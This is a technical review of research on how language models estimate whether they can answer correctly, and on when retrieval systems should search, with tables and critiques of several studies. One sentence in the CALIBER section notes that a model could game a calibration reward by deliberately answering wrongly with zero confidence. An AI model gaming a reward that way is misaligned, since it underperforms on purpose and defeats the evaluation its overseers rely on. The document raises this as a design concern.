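If three of the ten answers are correct, the loss is lowest at c = 0.3, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.64 at c = 0.9. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, but the errors average out over many states, so the expected loss is still lowest when c equals the true rate. Training requires reference answers, but the finished model needs only the question and the evidence.

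### Calibration and sensitivity to evidence

Li and colleagues set two requirements for the confidence. One is calibration, measured here against the success rate. The other is sensitivity to evidence. If s and t are two evidence states of the same problem, and p is the true success rate, then

c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s)

For example, if a paragraph raises the success rate by 0.4, it should raise confidence by about 0.4 too.

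To show why calibration isn't enough, they split the squared error into two parts. For a problem with m states, the average squared error is

(average c − average p)² + (1/2m²) Σ δ²

where δ is the change in confidence minus the change in success between two states, and the sum counts every pair in both directions. The first part measures whether confidence is right for the problem as a whole. The second measures whether it follows the evidence.

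Suppose a problem has two states with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and the confidence is 0.5 in both. The average confidence equals the average success rate, so the first part is zero. But the success rate differs by 0.8 between the states while the confidence stays the same, so the second part is (0.64 + 0.64)/8 = 0.16. This confidence is calibrated on average, but it can't help a system decide when to answer. If the confidence were 0 and 0.8, it would be 0.1 too low in both states, but it would differ between them by the same amount as the success rate, and the error would be only 0.01.

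### Results on diagnosis and multi-step questions

Li and colleagues used three datasets:

- **MIMIC:** 200 real emergency admissions, where the model chooses among four abdominal diseases.
- **MedQA:** 209 cases based on medical licensing questions, where the model names the diagnosis.
- **MuSiQue:** 280 questions that each require three facts from three paragraphs.

In the clinical cases, every state includes the patient's history, and the states differ in whether they add the physical examination, imaging and other tests. The models were Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All answered without writing out their reasoning first.

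The researchers measured sensitivity with the change correlation, which correlates the change in confidence with the change in success rate across pairs of states where one has more evidence than the other. Confidence that rises by the same amount whenever someone adds text does not raise this correlation. The table averages the results over the four models. The Brier scores compare confidence with the success rate, not with a single answer.

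| Dataset | Confidence | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Untrained | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| MedQA | Untrained | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| MuSiQue | Untrained | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
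| | SuffiCE | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

SuffiCE did best on all three measures for every model and dataset. Its largest improvement in Brier score was 60% relative to the untrained confidence, from 0.268 to 0.107 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on MedQA. Platt scaling, a simple rescaling, achieved most of that improvement by itself, lowering the score to 0.134. SuffiCE improved on Platt scaling by 5 to 28%. The gains in AUROC are better evidence that the training added something, because Platt scaling can't change the order of the scores.

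SuffiCE still has plenty of room for improvement, as its average Brier scores are more than 13 times those of a perfect estimator. A perfect estimator would score 0.003 to 0.008 rather than zero because the success rates come from only ten answers. The test sets are also small, with 60 to 80 problems each, and the paper's margins of error, which reflect differences between training runs, don't show how much the results might change with other problems.

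To test whether training needs examples with incomplete evidence, Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen for the same number of steps on complete evidence only. The change correlation on MuSiQue rose from 0.36 before training to 0.53, compared with 0.67 with the full method. So more than half of the gain came without any examples of missing evidence. The same was true on MedQA, but on MIMIC nearly all of the gain required such examples.

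### Decisive evidence and the amount of evidence

In MuSiQue's chain questions, each fact is needed to look for the next. One example asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the second names Ali as the first convert, and the third says that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. When the researchers removed a paragraph, they replaced it with an unhelpful one on a related subject, so the number of paragraphs didn't reveal the removal.

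With only the first two supporting paragraphs, the average results on chain questions were:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.06 |
| Untrained confidence | 0.71 |
| SuffiCE confidence | 0.16 |

The untrained confidence rose with each relevant paragraph, although the first two hardly helped without the third. SuffiCE, the trained confidence, stayed low until the third was added. When states had only two of the three supporting paragraphs, the untrained confidence was similar for every pair, but success and SuffiCE were high only for pairs that included the third. So the untrained confidence mostly reflected the amount of relevant evidence, while SuffiCE reflected whether the decisive paragraph was present.

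Li and colleagues conclude that SuffiCE detects whether the chain of reasoning is complete. Their comparison of paragraph pairs doesn't support this, because a pair that includes the last paragraph still lacks one of the others. The model may have learned the missing fact in training, or it may pick the only arbitrator mentioned in the text. The last paragraph contains the answer, so a model could learn to raise its confidence whenever the text contains a likely answer of the right kind. The same problem affects Uyar's probe for missing evidence.

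On MuSiQue, SuffiCE seems much better at detecting which paragraphs are present than at predicting which questions the model will get right. Among different questions with the same kind of evidence, such as all chain questions with only the first two paragraphs, the correlation between confidence and success was only 0.22 to 0.26, compared with 0.43 to 0.63 on the clinical datasets.

Results from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen show a similar pattern on a MedQA case about a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and has not passed any stool. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells.

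| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

SuffiCE is 0.30 too high with the history alone. It correctly rises when the biopsy report is added, but the report describes the findings as consistent with Hirschsprung's disease, so the model only had to copy the diagnosis. This makes the case a weak test of whether the model can recognize decisive medical evidence.

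### Low confidence with complete evidence

SuffiCE predicts whether a model will answer correctly, and a model can fail even when it has all the evidence it needs. One MuSiQue question, paraphrased here, asks when the party that Alaska generally supports took control of the chamber that sets the Senate's rules. Given all three supporting paragraphs, the same Qwen model gave the correct answer, January 2015, in two of ten attempts. SuffiCE's confidence was 0.19, close to the observed success rate of 0.2.

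However, this text is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A system that searched again whenever confidence was low would look for documents it didn't need, when a stronger model or more reasoning would be more likely to help. If a sufficiency probe classified the evidence as complete but SuffiCE predicted failure, the system could change how it answers instead of searching.

SuffiCE is designed to give high confidence when a model can answer from memory, as GPT-4o mini could on the Broncos question, so its confidence doesn't show whether a document supports the answer.

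### Whether the confidence is self-knowledge

Li and colleagues tested whether SuffiCE's confidence, which comes from the model's own output probabilities, depends on knowledge that only the model has about itself. They trained Qwen models to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing them any of Kimi's answers. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen matched or beat Kimi's predictions of its own success in Brier score on all three datasets, and in change correlation on MedQA and MuSiQue but not MIMIC. The smallest Qwen did much worse.

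This weakens the case for private self-knowledge, because Qwen had no access to Kimi's hidden states. Both models were given the evidence, and a capable reader can notice when the last step in a chain of evidence is missing. Qwen still had to learn from Kimi's record of successes. The result is useful in practice because a separate model could estimate the success of a system whose internal states are unavailable.

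Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a similar conclusion using MMLU exam questions. After training to predict success from the question alone, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do as well. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that neither model has an advantage.

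If two models usually succeed on the same questions, one can predict the other's success by predicting its own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On factual questions, the models were both right or both wrong in about 80% of cases. Across all questions, probes usually predicted a model's success about as well from another model's hidden states as from its own. On questions where only one of the two models was right, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

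This advantage is evidence that a model's hidden states contain some information specific to that model, such as whether it can recall a fact. But the test probably exaggerates the advantage's practical value. On these questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so anything in the second model's states that predicts its own success also predicts the first model's failure.

Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar small difference between two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Among trivia questions that only one model got right, each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. Li and colleagues report results for all test states together, so Kimi could have a similar advantage that doesn't show up in their results. They show that most of the useful prediction doesn't depend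 on self-knowledge, but they don't rule out that models have some.

### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. As a baseline, Li and colleagues asked models for the probability that they could answer correctly from the available information. The stated number had a better Brier score than the untrained probability of "A" on all three datasets for Kimi K2.6, but a worse score on all three for the smallest Qwen. Neither model's stated confidence followed the evidence well. On MIMIC, the change correlations were 0.25 for Kimi and 0.10 for the smallest Qwen, compared with 0.47 and 0.46 for SuffiCE. In Uyar's experiment, asking a model whether its context was sufficient also did worse than a probe, and Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence rose only weakly as hints accumulated.

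The form of the reply can affect how often a model expresses certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number from a scale.

Some of the error in stated numbers is easy to correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. For four models, the error was between 0.16 and 0.27. Rescaling the confidence using a separate set of questions reduced the error to 0.032 or less. Rescaling doesn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence, though, and it has to be redone when accuracy changes.

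*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after answering. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 after it. For five open models, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. Linear probes applied to the open models before they answered had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the models' stated confidence.

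Kale also reports that the probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence on facts and logic. But the comparison gives the probes an advantage. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the set. If a model is normally right 85% of the time and states 85% confidence, it will look 20 points overconfident on a set where it is right only 65% of the time. The probes were trained on the same selected mix, so they could adjust to it. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on ranking.

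Stated confidence can be unreliable even when a system answers first. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested systems from six AI companies on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. It found that answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 out of 100 were right far less often than that confidence implies. The systems also stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers, though this share doesn't show how often answers with that much confidence are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones.

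### Training the stated number

Comparing stated confidence with SuffiCE is somewhat unfair, because only SuffiCE involved training. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) trained models to state their confidence as a number before they reason and again after they answer. The target for the first number is the share of the model's attempts at that prompt that are correct, as in SuffiCE, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is correct. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, it should state 0.6 before every attempt, then a number near 1 after each correct answer and near 0 after each wrong one.

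A model's confidence before answering can be trained on whether a single answer is correct or on its success rate over many attempts. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the average squared error is lowest at a confidence of 0.6 with either target, although Finlay and colleagues argue that training on single answers would be a mismatch. Using the success rate mainly makes the training signal less noisy.

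On a set of mathematics problems, CALIBER reduced expected calibration error for a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best alternative that states confidence only once. CALIBER also trains the model to answer correctly, because otherwise the model could earn a perfect calibration reward by answering wrongly with a confidence of 0. SuffiCE avoids this problem by keeping the answering model frozen. The CALIBER experiments didn't vary the evidence for each question, so they don't show whether the model's stated confidence would fall if a key paragraph were missing.

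### New subjects and live use

Li and colleagues also trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on one clinical dataset and tested it on the other.

| Training and test data | Confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MIMIC, tested on MedQA | Untrained | 0.268 | 0.746 |
| | Trained on the other dataset | 0.189 | 0.779 |
| | Trained on the same dataset | 0.107 | 0.815 |
| Trained on MedQA, tested on MIMIC | Untrained | 0.124 | 0.689 |
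| | Trained on the other dataset | 0.167 | 0.746 |
| | Trained on the same dataset | 0.098 | 0.819 |

Training on either dataset improved the ranking on the other, but the level of confidence stayed close to the success rate in the training data. The model succeeds on 81% of MIMIC's test states and 50% of MedQA's, so it was overconfident on MedQA after training on MIMIC. After training on MedQA, it was so underconfident on MIMIC that its Brier score was worse than with no training. P(IK) had the same weakness on arithmetic. A small set of graded cases from the new subject might be enough to correct the level, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test transfer between the clinical cases and MuSiQue, which would be harder because the evidence is so different.

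The researchers prepared all the evidence states in advance, and they note that they haven't tested SuffiCE in live conversations or real clinical settings. A live system would keep searching until its confidence passed a threshold. If its confidence estimates contain random errors, it will tend to stop when an error raises the estimate. Its confidence could then be too high on the questions it answers, even if SuffiCE is well calibrated across all the states in the test.

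## Trials in retrieval systems

A retrieval system can decide whether to search for documents by estimating, from the question alone, whether the model can already answer correctly. After the model reads the retrieved text, the system can check whether that text is enough, and then answer, search again or decline.

GPT-4o mini's answers about Super Bowl 50 show why it is hard to decide when to search. Its scattered guesses about the theme would trigger a search, but its unanimous answers about the Broncos and "AFC" would not. Of those two answers, only the one about the Broncos was right.

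### Judging from a short draft

A rule that decides whether to search is called a gate. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, built one from the opening words of an answer. Their method, TARG, has the model write 20 tokens without any documents and then computes one of three uncertainty scores:

- **Entropy:** the average next-token entropy over the draft.
- **Margin:** the average of exp(−g/3), where g is the gap between the two highest token scores at each position. A tie gives 1 and a gap of 9 gives 0.05.
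- **Variance:** the average share of five random drafts that differ from the most common token at each position.

If the score passes a threshold, the system fetches five Wikipedia passages and the model uses them to answer. Otherwise the model answers from memory. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference and, in brackets, the share of questions that triggered a search.

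| Model and dataset | Never search | Always search | Entropy gate | Margin gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 (2.8%) | 62.2 (33.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 22.4 (12.4%) | 23.0 (12.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 38.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 (4.6%) | 39.6 (30.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 74.4 (52.4%) | 83.8 (0.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 (76.0%) | 36.6 (10.8%) |
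| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 53.8 | 48.6 | 55.4 (13.2%) | 57.6 (0.8%) |

Retrieving documents for every question lowered accuracy in all six cases, so the margin gate should be compared with never retrieving. The gate was more accurate than that baseline in every case, but some of the gains are too large to come from retrieval. With Llama on TriviaQA, the gate retrieved documents for 0.1% of questions, which can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet accuracy rose by 3.0 points. On NQ-Open, it retrieved documents for 0.8% of questions and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The models always picked their most likely token, so their answers to the other questions should have been the same with and without the gate. Something else must have differed between the runs, and it may have inflated the other gains too.

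Wang and colleagues prefer margin to entropy because recent models concentrate their next-token probabilities so strongly that entropy hardly varies. They also found that closed-book accuracy fell more steadily as the margin score rose than as entropy rose. The Llama rows of the table add little to this case, because when retrieval does harm, the gate that searches least will score best, whatever it measures. Only Qwen on PopQA allows a comparison at equal search rates, where margin led by 0.6 points.

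A gate of this kind helps only if retrieval does more good than harm on the questions it flags as uncertain. A separate analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that retrieval often did more harm. With Llama on TriviaQA, retrieval corrected an uncertain answer on 2.6% of all questions and replaced a correct but uncertain answer with a wrong one on 15.2%. It did more harm than good on all three datasets with Llama and on two of the three with Qwen. Questions about obscure subjects may be hard for the search engine as well as the model.

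TARG requires no training, but it needs a separate threshold for each kind of question. Llama scored 68.2% on TriviaQA with a threshold chosen on NQ-Open, and 83.6% with one chosen on TriviaQA. The lower score is close to the 66.8% that Llama got when it always searched with the same retriever.

### Comparing a gate with random retrieval

When retrieval helps some questions and hurts others, never searching and always searching are both easy baselines to beat. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) adds two stronger ones. One reads a smaller fixed number of passages, such as two, for every question, and the other retrieves only for randomly chosen questions. If a gate can't beat random retrieval on the same budget, its signal doesn't help it decide when to retrieve.

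Their signal is closed-book confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer that the model gives without documents. Depending on this confidence, the system reads zero, one or five passages. The advantage of a gate over random retrieval follows from one formula:

gain = share of questions chosen × (average benefit for chosen questions − average benefit for all questions)

On TriviaQA, the first passage raised accuracy by 23.6 points on average. A gate that gave one passage only to the half of the questions on which the model was least confident raised overall accuracy by 7.5 points more than giving one to a random half. The passage must therefore have raised accuracy by about 39 points on the low-confidence half.

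Dong and colleagues used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and about 2,000 questions per dataset. In some tests, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. In others, the system searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. In the table, "corrected" is the percentage of questions on which five passages turned a wrong answer right, and "spoiled" is the percentage on which they turned a right answer wrong. The last three columns give the gate's advantage, in percentage points, over the best policy that does not depend on the question.

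| Dataset, model, source | Corrected | Spoiled | Average of 0.5 passages | Average of 2 passages | Same, at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 33.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 44.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 18.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 | −2.7 |
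| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 12.3 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The passage numbers are upper limits on the average number of passages per question. With a limit of half a passage, many questions must be answered without any, and selecting those questions by confidence worked better than selecting them at random in every case. With a limit of two, the gate had a clear advantage only where retrieval made many answers worse.

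Dong and colleagues prove that, with no limit on passages, a perfect gate beats the better of never reading passages and always reading them by exactly the smaller of two rates, the share of answers the passages correct and the share they spoil. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, a perfect gate would gain 13.2 points, and the tested gate gained 5.1. With the pool, a perfect gate could add only 3.7 points to always reading five passages, because those passages spoiled few answers.

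The large gain for the 32-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions depends on how answers are graded. The main measure accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, and this model wrote longer answers when it had passages. Under exact match, the gain was 0.6 points instead of 3.5. The gain for the smaller model on TriviaQA was about the same under every measure.

### One passage or five

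Closed-book confidence was a much worse guide to how much to read than to whether to read at all. Dong and colleagues looked at questions where reading more changed whether the answer was correct, and measured how well low confidence distinguished answers that became correct from those that became wrong. AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 for going from no passage to one, but between 0.44 and 0.58 for going from one passage to five, and most of the intervals for the second step included 0.5.

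The definitions explain much of this difference. A first passage can correct the closed-book answer only if that answer was wrong, and can spoil it only if it was right. The AUROC for the first step therefore measures how well confidence detects closed-book errors, among questions where the passage changes whether the answer is right. The later step starts from the answer the model gives after reading a passage. Confidence in the answer it gave without that passage has no obvious bearing on whether the new one is right.

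The search engine's similarity scores for its passages sometimes did better. They reached 0.69 for the step from one passage to five in the Natural Questions pools and 0.61 in the MS MARCO pools, but were no better than chance elsewhere. Judging whether the first passage is sufficient after reading it would give a more direct signal, but this comparison included no signal of that kind.

The simple policies also outperformed the gate when they could read a fixed number of passages for every question. They led by 1.3 points on the TriviaQA pools with a limit of two passages, and by 2.1 points on the Natural Questions pools with a limit of three.

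Rescaling the confidence scores made them match accuracy far more closely but changed none of the gate's decisions, because those depend only on the order of the scores.

### The cost of asking first

A gate that uses closed-book confidence must get a closed-book answer to every question, including those it then sends to the search engine. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, a closed-book answer took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving one passage and answering from it. To be faster than always reading one passage, the gate must skip the search for more than 107/132, or 81%, of questions. To be faster than always reading five, which took 201 milliseconds, it must skip more than 53%.

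When Dong and colleagues took this time into account, the gate kept its advantage in only three of the seven cases, all with Wikipedia. In those three, it skipped the search for 60 to 86% of questions when the limit was two passages. In the other four, a system would do better to spend the time reading a passage for every question.

These timings come from answers of only a few tokens, so writing an answer takes about as long as checking confidence. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a closed-book answer took 2 to 10 seconds, so a 20-token draft added relatively little time. A probe at the end of the prompt could be faster than either method because the model wouldn't have to write anything. Dong and colleagues cite earlier systems that use hidden states to decide whether to retrieve, but they didn't include one in their comparison.

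### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose hidden-state probes for this purpose, and argue that a system should respond differently to two kinds of uncertainty. A model asked for the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, may never have learned the name, so the system should search. If the question is about Chelsea, the model's training data probably included several people who held the job at different times, so they recommend extra reasoning to list the candidates and pick the most recent.

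Their framework has one probe for missing knowledge and another for conflicting knowledge. The first predicts how often the relevant fact appeared in the model's training text, and a low count indicates missing knowledge. The second predicts the entropy of the different versions of the fact in that text. If four coaches appeared equally often, this entropy would be log 4, or 1.39 nats. Both probes use hidden states from a single pass over the question. The model reasons more if the conflict score is high, searches if the missing-knowledge score is high, and answers directly if both are low.

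Answer entropy can't distinguish conflict from missing evidence, because a model may give varied answers in both cases. More reasoning, the recommended response to conflict, can also fail. If Chelsea appointed a new coach after the training text ended, more reasoning will produce the wrong name, so the system needs to search.

In a preliminary experiment on Natural Questions, Dey and colleagues used semantic entropy, and separately a learned score based on token entropy, to decide when Llama-2-7B should search. They have not yet tested the probes.

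| Signal | Gain over never searching | Gain over always searching |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Token-entropy score | 4.7% | 2.1% |

These results support gating retrieval by uncertainty for one older model on one dataset. They don't show that a probe can separate missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge, or that doing so improves answers. The experiment also has no comparison with random retrieval. Uyar's probe failed to separate missing from misleading paragraphs, which is a reason for caution, although it was meant to detect problems in the prompt rather than in what the model learned.

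### Rating the text after reading it

Joren and colleagues used a second language model to rate whether retrieved text was enough to answer a question. They checked it on 115 hand-labeled examples. These were hard cases, in which the text often named people or things from the question without answering it. The researchers compared five automatic methods with the human labels.

| Method | Needs the reference answer? | Accuracy |
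|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Checking whether the text contains the answer | Yes | 80.9% |

The last row is relevant to the earlier question of whether sufficiency probes merely detect the answer in the text. Its precision and recall imply that 15 of the 62 sufficient texts did not contain the reference answer word for word, while 7 of the 53 insufficient ones did. Checking for the answer's words therefore classifies about four in five texts correctly, even on examples that Joren and colleagues chose to be difficult. A sufficiency probe has to do clearly better than that to show that it detects more than the answer's presence.

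The researchers used Gemini to label whether the text supplied with each question was sufficient to answer it, across three sets of questions. In MuSiQue, it rated the text insufficient for 55.4% of questions, although the dataset supplies 20 passages for each. When the text was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions with several steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more often than the others but also answered fewer of these questions correctly.

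The models declined fewer questions when they were given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is appropriate, since the text often contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text may make a model more confident, which would explain why it answers even when the text is insufficient.

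### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on whether the text is sufficient and how confident the model is in its answer. The system answers only when the regression's score passes a threshold. Declining whenever the text is insufficient would lose the many right answers that models give without sufficient text. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and should raise accuracy on those questions.

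Adding sufficiency to a rule that uses confidence alone increased accuracy on answered questions by 2 to 10%, depending on the model, dataset and coverage. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions, and over 10% for Gemma, a smaller model, when it answered only those with the highest scores.

Adding sufficiency produced no gain for Gemma on MuSiQue, and the regression gave it a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy of 18.4%, which left little for a second signal to add. The rater used for this test, FLAMe, may also have contributed. It can process only about 1,600 tokens at a time, so the researchers split the text into chunks and called it sufficient if any single chunk was. MuSiQue questions need two to four facts each, so this method could miss that a text was sufficient when those facts were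 in different chunks.

The method also requires a lot of computation. FLAMe has 24 billion parameters and must read all the retrieved text. For the open models, the confidence score required 20 sampled answers per question and repeated requests to judge them. A sufficiency probe like Uyar's could replace FLAMe with almost no extra computation. The confidence score could come from a trained estimate such as SuffiCE, but no trial of this kind has combined such an estimate with a probe.

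Joren and colleagues also tried to train models to decline by changing some training answers to "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

### When every sample rests on the same wrong text

In a retrieval system, any confidence score based on repeated answers can be high even when the search has led the model to a wrong answer. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the example of a question about which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search went to Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby, and the model answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five.

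Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. The probability of an answer r to a question q depends on which text c the system retrieves:

p(r|q) = Σ p(r|q, c) p(c|q)

If the system retrieves the same text every time, repeated sampling varies only how the model reads it. Agreement among the answers then shows that the model reads the text consistently, not that the text is right. Lock-in can also occur when the search repeatedly finds nothing and the model gives the same wrong answer from memory, as GPT-4o mini did with "AFC".

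The study compares two kinds of retrieval on 1,180 questions from medicine and Wikipedia. Dense retrieval finds passages whose vectors are close to the question's. Knowledge-graph retrieval turns the passages into a network of linked names and relations and follows links from the names in the question. Their accuracy did not differ detectably, but the graph lets a reader inspect which names and links led to an answer.

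With five samples per question, all five agreed for 42% of the wrong answers from graph retrieval and 59% of those from dense retrieval. These errors have the lowest possible dispersion, so at best they tie with correct answers. If a tie counts as half, no such agreement score can detect errors with an AUROC above 0.79 for graph retrieval or about 0.7 for dense retrieval, even if every correct answer were unanimous.

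Julka treats the percentages as upper limits on lock-in, since a model can also repeat a wrong answer when the retrieved text is good. The small number of samples inflates the percentages too. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time will give it in all five samples 59% of the time, so a larger sample would reveal disagreement in some of these cases.

### Requiring three checks to agree

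Julka's remedy is to check the retrieved passages and the graph as well as the answers. One score measures how much the five answers differ. Another uses an entailment model to test whether the retrieved passages support or contradict the answer. Only this check gave a warning in the Osireion case. A third measures whether the graph connects the names in the question to the name in the answer. It gave no warning in that case because the graph linked the question to Ramesses II.

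Accepting an answer only when all three scores indicated low risk gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for accepting every answer. But the rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, or roughly 90 if it was applied to all the questions. Comparing it with the 7.7% of answers that the best single score rates safest would be more useful, since any score that predicts errors at all should be more accurate on its safest 7.7% than on all answers.

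The 91.9% figure includes the clinical questions Julka used to set the thresholds. An automatic grader marked every accepted answer to those questions correct. Accuracy on the other datasets was 81.6%. The rule can't accept yes/no answers, because they contain no name for the graph check to look up.

Julka also reports that the scores for answer variation and passage support are almost uncorrelated (0.03), and interprets this as evidence that they carry complementary information. But the correlation could also be this low if one of the scores were mostly noise. The entailment model often judged specialist medical passages neutral, which gave many answers the same middle score.

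### A correlation of 0.85

*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with lock-in. Its system, EDAR, answers from retrieved text and calculates the average next-token entropy over the first 30 tokens. If the average exceeds 1.2, EDAR discards the answer and gives the complete documents to a model that can read about a million tokens. Across 2,000 answers, the correlation between entropy and hallucination was 0.85. When entropy was below 0.6, 94% of answers were grounded in the text, and when it was above 1.8, 72% were hallucinated.

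The answers came from 1,000 questions that the researchers wrote about financial filings. The test included misleading passages designed to produce high entropy, which favors the method because it adds many errors that entropy can detect. In a lock-in error, by contrast, a misleading passage makes the model more certain. Zhou and colleagues found such errors when they planted false claims in supporting passages.

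Olufadewa and colleagues examined 100 high-entropy failures and traced 67 to a passage that was on the right subject but factually wrong. Because the sample contained only high-entropy failures, it can't show how many such passages produced a wrong answer with low entropy.

The paper doesn't report who or what judged whether an answer was hallucinated, or whether the grades were yes or no. If they were, and the hallucination rate ranged from 6% at low entropy to 72% at high entropy, the correlation could not exceed about 0.7. A correlation of 0.85 would require graded scores, averages over groups of answers, or rates much closer to 0 and 100% at the extremes. Averaging removes the variation between individual answers, so it tends to produce a higher correlation than would be found when judging answers one at a time.

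It's also unclear which model's entropy the system uses. The method description refers to Llama 4 Maverick, which writes the answer, but the component list assigns entropy monitoring to Llama 4 Scout.

### Whether the entropy router works as reported

The router's results on two long-document benchmarks look strong.

| System | LongBench v2 | Infinity-Bench | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
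| Retrieved text only | 41.2% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Complete documents | 58.4% | 52.1% | 48.5 |
| EDAR | 56.9% | 51.4% | 9.8 |

EDAR sent 18.2% of questions to the long-document model and cost 70.7% less than using that model for every question. Random routing at the same rate would be expected to score about 44% on LongBench v2, so EDAR appears to beat it by more than 12 points.

EDAR's 15.7-point gain on LongBench v2 is surprisingly close to the maximum. Sending 18.2% of questions to another model can raise accuracy by at most 18.2 points, if every one changes from wrong to right. If the same share of questions went to the long-document model on LongBench v2, about 86% of them must have changed from wrong to right, even if none changed from right to wrong, yet that model answered only 58.4% of all questions correctly.

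Better retrieval may explain part of the gain. EDAR reorders its passages with an additional model before answering, while Olufadewa and colleagues describe the retrieval baseline as naive. They don't report how accurate EDAR was before it sent any questions to the larger model, so entropy's contribution is unknown. They also use a separate classifier to send some questions directly to the long-document model, but they found that it saved time without changing accuracy.

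### Choosing a signal for each decision

The table compares the signals by the strongest simple alternative that each study tested.

| Decision | Signal | Gain | Compared with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions get a scarce passage | Closed-book confidence (Dong and colleagues) | 1.0 to 7.5 points | Best policy that ignores the question | A closed-book answer to every question |
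| Whether to search, with no shortage of passages | Closed-book confidence (Dong and colleagues) | 0 to 5.1 points | Same | Same |
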